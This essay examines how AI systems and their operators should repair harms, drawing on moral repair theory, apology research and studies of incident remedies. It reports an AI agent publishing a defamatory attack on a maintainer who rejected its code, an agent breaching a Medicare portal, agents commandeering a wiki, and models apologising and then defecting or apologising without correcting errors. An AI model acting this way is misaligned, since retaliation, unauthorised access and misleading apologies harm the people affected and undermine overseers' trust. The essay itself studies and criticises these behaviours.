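People tend to blame whoever is visible. In 2020 British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had adjusted, including those of students in Bangladesh. Many students there had blamed their teachers, who had no say in the system, and later apologised to them. The teachers still resented the boards for using them "as human shields". *After Harm* (Wong and Rieder, 2025) takes the case from a study by Ehsan and colleagues. An AI that takes all the blame can shield its operator in the same way.

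Wong and Rieder argue that the usual responses to algorithmic harm are not enough. An organisation can shut the system down, reverse its decisions and pay compensation, yet the students in Bangladesh still felt a "deep sense of injustice" after their grades had improved. Wong and Rieder turn to the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, whose book *Moral Repair* (2006) starts from the view that nobody can undo a wrong, so everything depends on what people do next. Walker sets out six tasks:

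1. Place responsibility on those who did the wrong or share in it.
2. Acknowledge and address the harm.
3. Reaffirm the standards that the wrong put in doubt.
4. Restore trust that people share those standards and will act on them.
5. Give people grounds to hope that this trust is deserved.
6. Where possible, reconnect those who did the wrong with those they harmed.

For an algorithm, the first task is to identify the developers, the organisations that deployed it and whoever authorised its use. Wong and Rieder want them to offer public admissions, apologies and assurances that the harm will not recur, as well as compensation. If nobody responds, the victim may suffer what Walker calls a "second injury", the humiliation of being ignored.

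The argument is most convincing for serious wrongs by institutions that people depend on. It rests largely on one case, which shows that resentment can outlast a reversed decision but does not show that an apology from the boards would have ended the resentment. For a smaller harm, full moral repair may be more than the victim wants. The flatmate might only want her records back before the filing date, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

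An AI can help with the first two tasks by admitting what it did and pointing to the people responsible. It can do much less about the others, because trust in an operator depends on how the operator behaves. Wong and Rieder also consider cases where many people and systems contributed to the harm and nobody seems individually responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. They tentatively suggest that the duty of repair then falls to the community, which should recognise the victims and uphold its standards. This may help a victim whose wrongdoer refuses to act, but it is risky as a first resort, because a company could claim its responsibility is too diffuse to trace and leave the repair to everyone else.

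### How often harmed people get a remedy

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies drawn mainly from news reports. They first identified ten kinds of response by studying 200 incidents in which somebody had done more than make a statement. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to record which responses had occurred in each incident and who had made them, based on the incident's summary and linked articles. Its results matched human coding of 200 incidents 87% of the time for the responses and 79% for who had made them.

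| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (34%), lawsuits (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal or recall (11%), redesign (11%), new laws or policies (7%), discontinuation (4%) |

Some of these labels are generous. A company's statement counts as acknowledgment even if it denies the harm. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, it released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was to blame. Penalties count as a remedy, although a fine generally goes to a regulator rather than the people harmed. Compensation, which Xiao and colleagues found in 65 incidents, is closer to what a victim would call a remedy. They classify the removal of harmful content as reform, but for someone an AI has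 defamed, removal may be the most important remedy.

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53. People who, like the flatmate, were harmed without using the AI are rarely recorded as taking any action. They brought lawsuits in 27 incidents, joined public outcry in a handful, and had no recorded part in deciding on compensation or redesign.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Newspapers seldom report a quiet refund, so the repository probably misses many private remedies. An error rate of 13% is also large compared with a response that occurs in 6% of incidents. But coding errors alone can't easily explain the gap between 489 and 53, and that gap supports the rule that an AI should direct people to a remedy instead of only making a statement.

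### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires new code to involve a human who understands it. The agent responded with a public post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. A second post under the agent's account name, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), listed plans to appeal to the other maintainers and to document future incidents.

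The maintainers objected, and Shambaugh replied that such a post was "a wholly inappropriate response". An apology followed within about a day. It began "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer" and admitted a breach of the project's code of conduct, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that it also promised to de-escalate and to read project policies before contributing. heise's *WTF* quotes a further promise to focus on the work, not on people. The quoted passages admit bad conduct but do not correct any false statement about Shambaugh.

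Very little repair followed. The Register reported that somebody had taken the attack down, though a copy remained in the site's edit history. But heise found the post still online, and Shambaugh later wrote that it had not come down after the apology. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. A correction at the top of the attack would have reached those readers, who could easily have missed an apology in a separate post. Shambaugh did most of the repair himself, spending hours that same day on a public rebuttal.

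He also asked GitHub, the site that hosted the code and the agent's account, not to delete the account, so that a public record would survive. An agent that erased its attack to make amends might therefore have destroyed evidence its victim wanted to keep. It would have done better to correct the post at once, save a copy, and ask him whether to remove it.

For days, nobody took responsibility for the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the agent's deployer as unknown. GitHub told The Register that the holder of an automated account is responsible for what the account does, but did not say whether the holder must supply a working public email address or reply to complaints. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's account disputed that the operator was responsible, arguing that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an autonomous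 agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because an operator can switch the agent off.

The operator then came forward, still anonymously, and called the project a social experiment. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period, which suggests that no human was doing the work. But the operator could have sent it instructions during that time, and nobody outside has logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", although the context suggests a missing "not". Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be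 an AI. Willison (2026) also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that a person could easily prompt one to do it.

Even if the account is true, the operator contributed heavily to the harm. The agent's personality file, which the agent could edit, contained the line "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when it had been added. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days without explaining why. The operator's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, began "If this 'experiment' personally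 harmed you", although Shambaugh had already described the harm in detail. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. But the operator remained anonymous, so Shambaugh could not hold anyone to a correction or seek compensation.

News coverage of the case led to a second AI harm, which ended differently. The technology magazine Ars Technica published an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The magazine retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh still wanted a clearer explanation of the retraction, but he thought accountability had worked because readers knew who had made the mistake and could press the magazine to earn back their trust.

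### Late disclosure

Shambaugh knew about the harm at once but not who was behind it. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, the government responsible for the portal did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgments can be right, because for about three months the government could not check what the agent had reached, warn anyone affected, or decide for itself how serious the breach was.

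*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident that was disclosed late, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI had apparently known about this for months before it became public.

An operator has reasons to delay telling people that its AI has harmed them, since early reports are often wrong and investigations take time. The restorative codes set no deadline for disclosure, because a victim of crime usually knows about the crime before anyone proposes a meeting. People harmed by an AI may not know, so rules for AI need a deadline. The operator should tell them soon after it discovers the harm, even if it can say only what the agent accessed and what remains unknown, and send corrections as the investigation continues.

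## Can an AI apologise, and what should it say?

Someone who has been harmed usually expects an apology as well as a prompt, factual report of what happened. Language models readily produce the words of an apology, but philosophers dispute whether a machine can apologise. The answer affects which words a developer should train a model to use.

### What an apology contains

The sociologist Nicholas Tavuchis, in *Mea Culpa* (1991), treated regret and sorrow as central to an apology. In Tavuchis's account, someone calls attention to a wrong, the wrongdoer apologises without offering any excuse or explanation, and the injured person may then forgive. The psychiatrist Aaron Lazare, in *On Apology* (2004), instead counted explanation as one of an apology's four parts, along with acknowledging the offence, showing remorse and making reparation. Lazare thought an apology succeeds when it meets the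 injured person's needs, such as restored dignity, and that a good explanation can help with that.

The philosopher Nick Smith set a stricter standard in *I Was Wrong* (2008). His "categorical apology" has twelve features. The wrongdoers set out the facts, accept blame, and are the right people to accept it. They name each harm instead of apologising for a smaller one, and identify the moral principle they broke, which the victim shares. They treat the victim as a moral agent, regret the act unconditionally, and speak to the victim directly. They commit to reform and redress, mean what they say, and feel appropriate emotions, such as guilt and sympathy. Smith offers this as a benchmark, not a definition, so an apology can lack several features and still count. A recorded apology for a telephone queue has perhaps two, since it admits the delay and reaches the caller.

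Restorative practitioners use a shorter list of what an apology should include. George Washington University's *Tips for Effective and Meaningful Apologies*, which adapts guidance from a restorative justice centre in San Diego, asks students to describe what happened, their role in it and how they feel about it. They should then say what they will stop doing and what they will start doing to repair the harm. It warns that an insincere apology often causes further harm, and it leaves the recipient free to decline even a good one.

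### Which parts matter to people

Lewicki, Polin and Lount tested six components of an apology, alone and in combination, in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (2016). According to Ohio State University's article *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), participants imagined that they ran an accounting department and were considering an applicant who had once filed an incorrect tax return for a client and had apologised when confronted. In the first study, 333 adults learned only which components the apology contained. In the second, 422 students read the apology itself. Both groups rated how effective, credible and adequate it was.

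Apologies with more components were more effective. Accepting responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair. Expressing regret, explaining what happened and declaring repentance roughly tied for third, and asking for forgiveness mattered least. Half of the participants were told that a job applicant had filed a client's tax return incorrectly because they did not know the rules, and half that the applicant had knowingly filed a false return. Each component mattered about as much in one case as in the other, but participants accepted apologies for dishonesty less readily. In both studies, however, participants were judging a potential employee who had not harmed them. A client who had to deal with the tax office might have ranked the offer of repair first.

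*Apologies and Legal Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2003) gave participants a decision closer to one a victim would face. In the first of two studies, 145 university employees imagined that a cyclist had knocked them down, broken their arm and offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Some read no apology, some read a partial apology that began "I am so sorry that you were hurt" and expressed only sympathy, and others read a full apology that added "The accident was all my fault" and admitted to riding too fast.

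| Apology | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial (sympathy only) | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full (sympathy and fault) | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

These often-quoted figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only about twenty people read each version. Four other versions explained whether a court could use the apology as evidence. When Robbennolt compared full and partial apologies across all six versions that contained one, the difference in settlement was not statistically significant. Apologies also did not significantly affect settlement in the second study, in which 361 people read cases that also varied in injury severity and evidence of fault.

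The effect on how people saw the cyclist is more reliable because it appeared in both studies. People who read a full apology thought the cyclist more moral, more regretful and more likely to be careful in future. A partial apology generally did little better than no apology. When the cyclist was clearly at fault, people who received only sympathy expected the cyclist to be less careful in future than people who received no apology did. Sympathy alone seemed better than nothing when the fault was unclear or the injury was minor. An agent that has deleted someone's file is clearly at fault, so offering only sympathy, as in "I'm sorry for the inconvenience", is a poor choice.

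Repairing the harm may matter more than the wording of an apology. *Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) showed 100 people stories in which someone powerful had acted with prejudice, such as a musician who underpaid her only technician of colour. Each story ended with an apology, an act of reparation, both or neither. On average, reparation raised ratings of the response by 1.30 points and an apology raised them by 0.87. The reported figures imply that an apology raised ratings by about 1.3 points without reparation but only about 0.45 points with it. The result suggests that an agent that has already restored a lost file has less need to apologise well, although losing a file is not much like suffering discrimination.

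People value acceptance of responsibility more than any other part of an apology, and it is one of the hardest parts for an AI to offer truthfully. They also treat a full apology as a sign that the wrongdoer will take more care. That inference is often reasonable for a neighbour on a bicycle, but a language model can generate the same words whether or not anything will change.

### Which parts an AI can supply

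Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, reviewed 85 articles on apologies by AI systems, including robots, from 2020 to 2023. They drew twelve components from research on human apologies. Nine usually appear in the words themselves:

- a cue such as "sorry"
- responsibility
- affirmation, which means showing awareness of the problem and its impact
- explanation
- moral admission
- regret
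- reform
- repair
- petition, or a request for forgiveness

The other three are dialogue with the victim, engagement with the victim's feelings, and demonstration, which means doing what the apology promised. Of the 85 articles, 66 reported research with human participants and only two were technical. Researchers have therefore learned much more about how people react to apologies from machines than about how to build a machine that can act on its apology.

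Harland and colleagues argue that a system can apologise only if it can attribute the fault, explain what caused it and adapt its behaviour afterwards. To apologise without waiting for a complaint, it must also be able to detect the failure.

An agent with a good log can often name its error, and it can offer a remedy if it has permission to undo what it did. Explaining the error is harder, because the agent's account of why it acted may just copy what a person would say. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) quotes an exchange from 2024 in which a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man. Gemini blamed "a subconscious bias on my part". A person might explain the lapse that way, but nothing suggests that Gemini had examined its own workings. The reply also mentioned historical stereotypes, which are a more plausible cause.

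Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot truly apologise. People who apologise take a stance towards the person they wronged as well as reporting a fact, and this requires first-person attitudes. A chatbot uses the word "I" because its training text is full of it, and they see no reason to think that an attitude lies behind the word. An apology also requires a moral agent who can commit to acting differently. Many chatbots retain nothing once the user closes the window, and even if a chatbot does better next time, the improvement does not show that its earlier apology expressed a decision to change.

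They add that chatbots apologise merely because somebody complains. In one test, also from 2024, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an answer a few days earlier had cost $130. Copilot had no record of the error, but said it was "really sorry" and wanted to "help make things right", and then asked what the topic had been.

One reply is that users can treat such an apology as a useful fiction. Magnus and colleagues accept that this might work for factual statements, because someone who pretends that a chatbot is telling them something can still learn about the world. Pretending that it is sorry teaches them only about an imaginary character. But they allow that apologies would give users real information about what had gone wrong if the system apologised more for worse errors and declined to apologise when it had been right.

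*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025), which all three of these philosophers co-wrote, uses a looser standard for its experiments. It counts a chatbot's words as an apology, or at least a "quasi-apology", if they would be an apology when said sincerely by a person. It distinguishes empathic apologies, which focus on the harm and on regret, from explanatory ones, which describe how the error happened. An AI can make an explanatory apology true by getting the facts right, but an empathic apology depends on feelings that the AI may not have.

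The argument about memory is the easiest to answer because it depends on the product. Some assistants keep notes between sessions, as Magnus and colleagues acknowledge. The argument about attitudes is harder, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have anything like beliefs. Developers can write a good rule without settling that question. A model should not claim to feel remorse, since nobody can show that it does. It also doesn't need to say that it feels nothing, since a person who has just lost a file rarely wants to discuss whether software has feelings.

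An AI should be careful about promising not to repeat a mistake. A conversation does not by itself retrain the underlying model, so an agent usually cannot guarantee "I will never do this again." It can report a change that somebody could check, such as "I have added a line to this project's instructions telling me to check dates before deleting anything." The added line makes a repeat less likely, although the model could still ignore it. A setting that blocks deletion without the user's approval is better because it does not depend on the model remembering or following an instruction.

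### Whose apology is it?

*On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) examines whether it is morally acceptable for developers and operators to make a robot apologise. The case against is that apologising involves acknowledging responsibility, which present robots cannot bear. A robot's apology therefore encourages people to blame the robot and makes the people and organisations behind it harder to see. Kureha also worries that frequent robot apologies could make human ones mean less. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech in 2016, the apology came from Microsoft and not from Tay, in line with these objections.

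Kureha finds some robot apologies permissible under present norms, because people already accept some apologies from one another that fall short of the ideal, and many robot failures do little harm. Kureha's examples include Erica, a Japanese android that says it is sorry when it fails to catch what someone said and asks them to repeat it. Such an apology is unlikely to make anyone lose a claim for compensation. Kureha adds that researchers should also question the norms themselves.

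This suggests that the limits of an AI's apology depend on the stakes. A brief "sorry" for a misheard word is harmless, but when someone has lost money or work, an AI's apology must not replace one from the people responsible.

Kureha follows a common classification in which an apology makes three admissions: I did it, it was wrong, and I am responsible. Someone who makes only the first two is offering an excuse. By that test, an agent that says "I deleted the file, and that was a mistake, but the company that runs me is responsible" is making an excuse, even if every word is true. But the classification was designed for people, who can normally accept responsibility and may be dodging it when they don't. Harland and colleagues separate causing a harm from being accountable for it, because accountability requires understanding and control. An agent can truthfully admit that it caused the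 harm, and it isn't dodging responsibility if it also says who can answer for it.

The operator can then supply the missing part. Kureha says a human and a robot might apologise together without confusing anyone about blame, but cannot see why the robot would be needed. One reason is that the agent has the log and is present when the user discovers the loss, while the operator's staff may not read the complaint until Monday. The agent can give the facts at once, and a named person can apologise later if the harm is serious. Until then, the agent should not write "we take full responsibility" on the operator's behalf unless the operator has authorised it to.

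Operators may hesitate to apologise because a court could treat the apology as an admission of fault. Several American states have passed laws that keep some apologies out of evidence, but critics say a protected apology is worth little because the person making it risks nothing. But in Robbennolt's study, people who knew a court could not use the cyclist's apology thought it as sincere and sufficient as other people did. However, they were judging a neighbour who apologised soon after an accident, and Robbennolt notes they might be more sceptical of a corporation.

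### Apologising too often

Research on people gives some support to the worry that routine apologies lose their value. In their review, Szanton and colleagues describe an experiment by Okimoto and colleagues (2015) that drew participants' attention to how common public apologies had recently become. These participants became more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying. Other studies in the review suggest that an apology seems more sincere when the wrongdoer gives something up to make it, and that one made without sacrifice can backfire. In one bargaining experiment, an apologetic message sent with an unfair offer provoked retaliation. A chatbot gives up nothing when it apologises, and it can produce any number of apologies.

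It is much less clear that machines' apologies will devalue human ones. The experiments concern apologies by people, though Szanton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Flanagan and colleagues in which six- and seven-year-olds accepted an apology from a robot more readily than one from a human. They suggest that the children may have seen the human as merely following a social rule. If so, children already discount routine apologies from people, but we can't tell from the study how years of apologies from chatbots would affect adults.

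Apologising too readily predictably weakens an AI's own apologies. If an assistant says it is "deeply sorry" about a misplaced comma, the user can't tell from the same words that deleting a thesis is more serious. Apologising for a correct answer is worse, because the user may conclude that the answer was wrong. This is a form of sycophancy. An assistant can correct a trivial slip without apologising, and when a user complains about a correct answer, it should explain why it stands by that answer.

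### One deleted file, three replies

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to clear out old drafts of a report and keep the latest. The agent keeps a file called "Report final" and deletes "Report v3", which she edited on Sunday. Its log records that it compared the file names and never read the dates. Deleted files stay in the drive's bin for thirty days, and the agent has permission to restore them. The agent keeps no memory between sessions. The app can require approval before each deletion, but that setting is off. The teacher asks where Sunday's work has gone.

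An over-apology might read: "I am so incredibly sorry! This is entirely my fault, and I feel terrible. I know how devastating this must be for you. I promise it will never happen again. Please forgive me!"

An evasive reply might read: "I'm sorry for any confusion. It looks as though that file may no longer be available. Files can sometimes go missing when a folder is reorganised. You may want to check your backups."

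A truthful reply might read: "I deleted the wrong draft. You asked me to keep the latest one, but I removed 'Report v3', which you edited on Sunday. I can see from the log that I compared the file names but not the dates. I have restored the file from the bin. Could you check that Sunday's changes are there? I will not remember this mistake in a new session, but if you turn on 'Ask before deleting', the app will block any deletion you have not approved. If anything is missing, you can reach the company that runs me at this address."

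The table marks the nine explicit components from Harland and colleagues' list.

| Component | Over-apology | Evasion | Only what is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | "So incredibly sorry" | "Sorry", but for "confusion" | None |
| Responsibility | Overstated, since the approval setting also played a part | None | Admits deleting the wrong draft |
| Affirmation | Guesses at her feelings but does not name the file | Vague about whether the file is gone | Names the file and the work at risk |
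| Explanation | None | Misleading, because the agent deleted the file itself | Compared names and did not check dates |
| Moral admission | None | None | None |
| Regret | Claims a feeling that nobody can verify | None | None |
| Reform | A promise it cannot guarantee | None | A setting that blocks unapproved deletions |
| Repair | None | Leaves it to her | Restores the file and gives a contact |
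| Petition | Asks for forgiveness | None | None |

The evasive reply is close to what Kureha would call a denial, even though it opens with "sorry". After the over-apology, the teacher still does not know which file has gone or whether she can get it back. The over-apology looks generous, but the agent is asking her for a favour, which is to forgive it.

The truthful reply leaves out "sorry", which some people would find cold. Adding the word once at the start would probably do no harm, because the file is back and most people would read it as a courtesy. The reply could also be shorter. Harland and colleagues point out that few apologies need every component, and a teacher in a hurry may want only the admission and the restored file. If the bin had been empty, the agent would have had to tell her so plainly, and an apology from someone at the company would have mattered more.

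Counting components would rank the over-apology above the truthful reply, because it covers six of the nine headings and the truthful reply covers only five. The over-apology also accepts responsibility, the part that people in Lewicki and colleagues' experiments valued most. Anyone who grades an AI's apologies therefore has to check each statement against the log and what the system can actually do.

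## Do AI systems act on their apologies, and how do people take them?

People can check a log to confirm that an agent deleted the wrong file, but they can't check its promise to behave better until it acts again. In conversation, an apology can also suggest that the speaker has changed their mind, which a user can check only by comparing the new answer with the old one. Two large studies from autumn 2026 made these comparisons for language models, and both found that an apology was often a poor guide to what the model did.

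### Apologies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The study scored the game in penalty points, so lower scores are better.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 points each | You get 10, opponent gets 0 |
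| **You defect** | You get 0, opponent gets 10 | 6 points each |

Whatever the opponent does, a player gets fewer penalty points by defecting (0 instead of 2, or 6 instead of 10). But if both players defect, each gets 6 points, when both could have cooperated and got 2. The study also used two variants in which mutual defection gave each player 8 points. In the harsher variant, mutual cooperation gave each player 5.

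The researchers told the models how the first round had supposedly ended, rather than having them play it, so that they could compare apologies after all four outcomes. For example, a model might read that it had defected against a cooperating opponent, leaving the opponent with 10 penalty points. It then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. The opponent, a second copy of the same model, did the same. Each then saw the other's decision and message and chose whether to cooperate or defect in the next round, which was the last.

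In most trials, the models also read about one earlier round and who had apologised after it. In a separate experiment, a model that apologised could also compensate its opponent by taking over some of the opponent's penalty points. The two experiments produced 8,640 game records from four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3.

When one player defects and the other cooperates, only the defector has anything to apologise for. In the trials with an earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after its own defection than after its opponent's, and Gemini 97 points more often. The gap for Claude was only 14 points. Mistral apologised 11 points more often after its opponent's defection than after its own.

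Claude's apologies depended on who had apologised before. After defecting against a cooperating opponent, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23% if it alone had. People may exchange courtesies this way, but a wrongdoer owes an apology whether or not the victim apologised last time.

The table shows what happened after a model defected against a cooperating opponent and apologised. The last two columns come from the experiment with compensation.

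| Model | Model cooperated next | Opponent cooperated next | Apologies with compensation | Compensated apologies followed by mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always acted on their apologies, although their opponents often defected anyway. A victim who has just received 10 penalty points has good reason to be wary, so the wrongdoer's next move is a better measure of the apology than the victim's. Claude's apologies also gave some indication of what it would do next. After defecting, it cooperated in 73% of trials if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. Mistral could be less likely to cooperate after apologising. When both players had defected, it cooperated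 in 49% of trials if it apologised and 94% if it didn't.

The widest gap between words and actions came in 30 trials in which one copy of Mistral had cooperated, the other had defected, and neither knew of an earlier round. In every trial, both copies apologised and then defected. The victim had nothing to apologise for, and one could excuse its defection as retaliation, but the wrongdoer defected again after apologising.

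### Compensation and confusion

A payment might be better evidence than words alone that a wrongdoer means to change. After every compensated apology from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, both players cooperated. GPT-5.5 made only one uncompensated apology after defecting alone, so its results allow almost no comparison. Gemini made 22 such apologies and cooperated after all of them, but its opponent defected after 18. This suggests that opponents responded to the payment, but Gemini chose when to pay, so the trials where it paid may have differed in other ways.

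For the other two models, compensation was a poor predictor of cooperation. Claude's apologies led to mutual cooperation in 9 of 16 trials without compensation but only 3 of 14 with it. Mistral always gave compensation, but defected again in 12 of its 30 trials. Giving up points was also less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the trial ended after the next move and the points had no further effect. Outside a game, compensation has value even if it doesn't predict better behaviour. If an operator pays to recover the flatmate's tax records, she has her records back even if the operator's next agent is just as careless.

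Some of the mismatch between words and actions may come from confusion. The models saw the choices as Option A (defect) and Option B (cooperate), and sometimes mixed them up. In the compensation experiment, Claude apologised in ten trials after both players had cooperated, and both players defected after every apology. In one apology, it proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA", which would have made both players worse off. Claude may have intended to cooperate and misread the penalties. The opponent loses the same points either way, but the developer needs to know the cause, because training a model to keep its promises will not stop it from misreading the penalties.

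Other messages were inaccurate in different ways. Mistral sent "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation" both after it defected and after its opponent defected. Gemini once declined to compensate an opponent who had 10 penalty points. It wrote "I cannot take on extra penalty points now", although Gemini had none. It did keep the promise to cooperate that it made in the same message.

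The study shows how well an apology predicted a model's next choice, but not how often agents repeat real harms. Defecting again saves points in the game, but an agent usually gains nothing by deleting a second folder. Each model also faced only a copy of itself and apologised for choices it had never made. Because the models decided when to apologise, the results cannot show that apologising changed anyone's behaviour.

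### Apologising without conceding

When a user disputes an AI system's answer, the system's next answer is the closest equivalent to action after an apology. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history to 14 models. The questions asked for facts, explanations or advice. The researchers then sent scripted objections, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", whether or not the answer was right. Another language model recorded whether each of the 32,340 replies apologised and whether it kept, softened, dropped or replaced the original claim.

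About a third of the replies (32.7%) contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, so roughly one reply in five apologised without changing the claim. Of the replies without an apology, 68% kept the original claim. A user who reads "I apologise" therefore learns very little about whether the answer has changed.

The models also apologised more often when the objection was stronger, in 42.4% of replies to strong objections compared with 22.5% of replies to mild ones, although the stronger wording added no evidence. These figures support Magnus and colleagues' criticism that chatbots apologise merely because somebody has complained.

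When the question asked for a fact, the models were usually right to keep their claim, because about 96% of their first answers to these questions were correct. Their mistake in such cases was to apologise. One model correctly gave 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell. When the user objected, it replied "You are right!", gave 1989 again and added "My apologies for the error." The user cannot tell what the apology is for, and may conclude that 1989 is wrong. A better reply would be: "The Wall did fall in 1989. Germany reunified in 1990, if that is the date you have in mind."

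An apology does more damage when it leaves a wrong answer unchanged. Suppose an assistant gives a user the wrong filing date for her taxes. She questions it, and the assistant apologises for the confusion and repeats the date in a longer sentence. She may assume that the assistant has checked the date, and stop looking for the right one. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake an apology for a correction, though they did not test how people read the replies.

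Requests for advice seldom have a single correct answer, and an objection without evidence can still prompt a useful second look. In one conversation about migraines occurring three or four times a week, the user objected that the advice could cause real harm. The model apologised, dropped its original advice and said that such frequent migraines needed professional evaluation, which was probably an improvement.

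Models also differed in how often they conceded when they apologised. Grok 4.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 72B kept their claim in more than 85% of the replies in which they apologised, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B conceded more often than not. Someone used to one assistant's apologies may therefore misjudge whether another assistant has changed its position.

The share of apologies that conceded nothing is uncertain. Two human experts who labelled a sample of replies agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply apologised, but only 69% of the time on what had happened to the claim. When they disagreed about the claim, it was often over whether the model had kept it or softened it. The scripted objections are a larger limitation. Real users often say why they think an answer is wrong, and a good model should then be readier to change it. Users may also object several times,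 while the models in this study faced a single objection.

### Which apologies users prefer

People often cannot see whether an AI has acted on its apology, so they judge the apology by its wording. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people short conversations in which a chatbot made an error and a fictional user, Alice, noticed it. Participants then chose between two apologies. The researchers compared empathic and explanatory apologies with a rote one, which said only "I'm sorry" before correcting the error.

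| Error | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing time zones in a booking | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching because Alice is a woman | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic ahead of both others |
| Inventing a reference to a research paper | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. This type of apology worked less well for the sexist career advice. The chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought this was an excuse. In the empathic version, the chatbot said less about the cause and more about the harm, admitting that biased recommendations can unfairly limit people's choices.

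The explanation for the invented reference was that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. This is also a reason to doubt the replacement reference, which may be why participants did not clearly prefer the explanation. Of those who chose the rote apology, 61% liked it for being short and direct.

These preferences apply only to successful repairs, because every apology in the study came with a correction that worked, and Alice was always satisfied. No version corrected the error without apologising, so the study could not test whether users want an apology at all. Participants also had no way to check the explanations, which the researchers had written. A developer who trains a model on such preferences could reward plausible explanations whether or not they are true.

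### Trust and continued use

People's stated trust in an AI can differ from their behaviour. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes an experiment by Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche in which 261 people used chatbots that made a mistake. Some chatbots apologised or asked the user where they had gone wrong. Others showed which details had led to the result, or offered alternatives. Both approaches restored stated trust about equally well, but people were more likely to keep using a chatbot that had explained its result.

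People also think better of a chatbot that corrects its own error. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot later corrected the statement. All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by about the same amount, but people who got the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups.

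This is a good reason for an AI to correct itself without waiting for a complaint. But some participants read too much into the correction. One said that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction, and Drew had learned nothing. Robbennolt's participants drew a similar conclusion from the cyclist's full apology.

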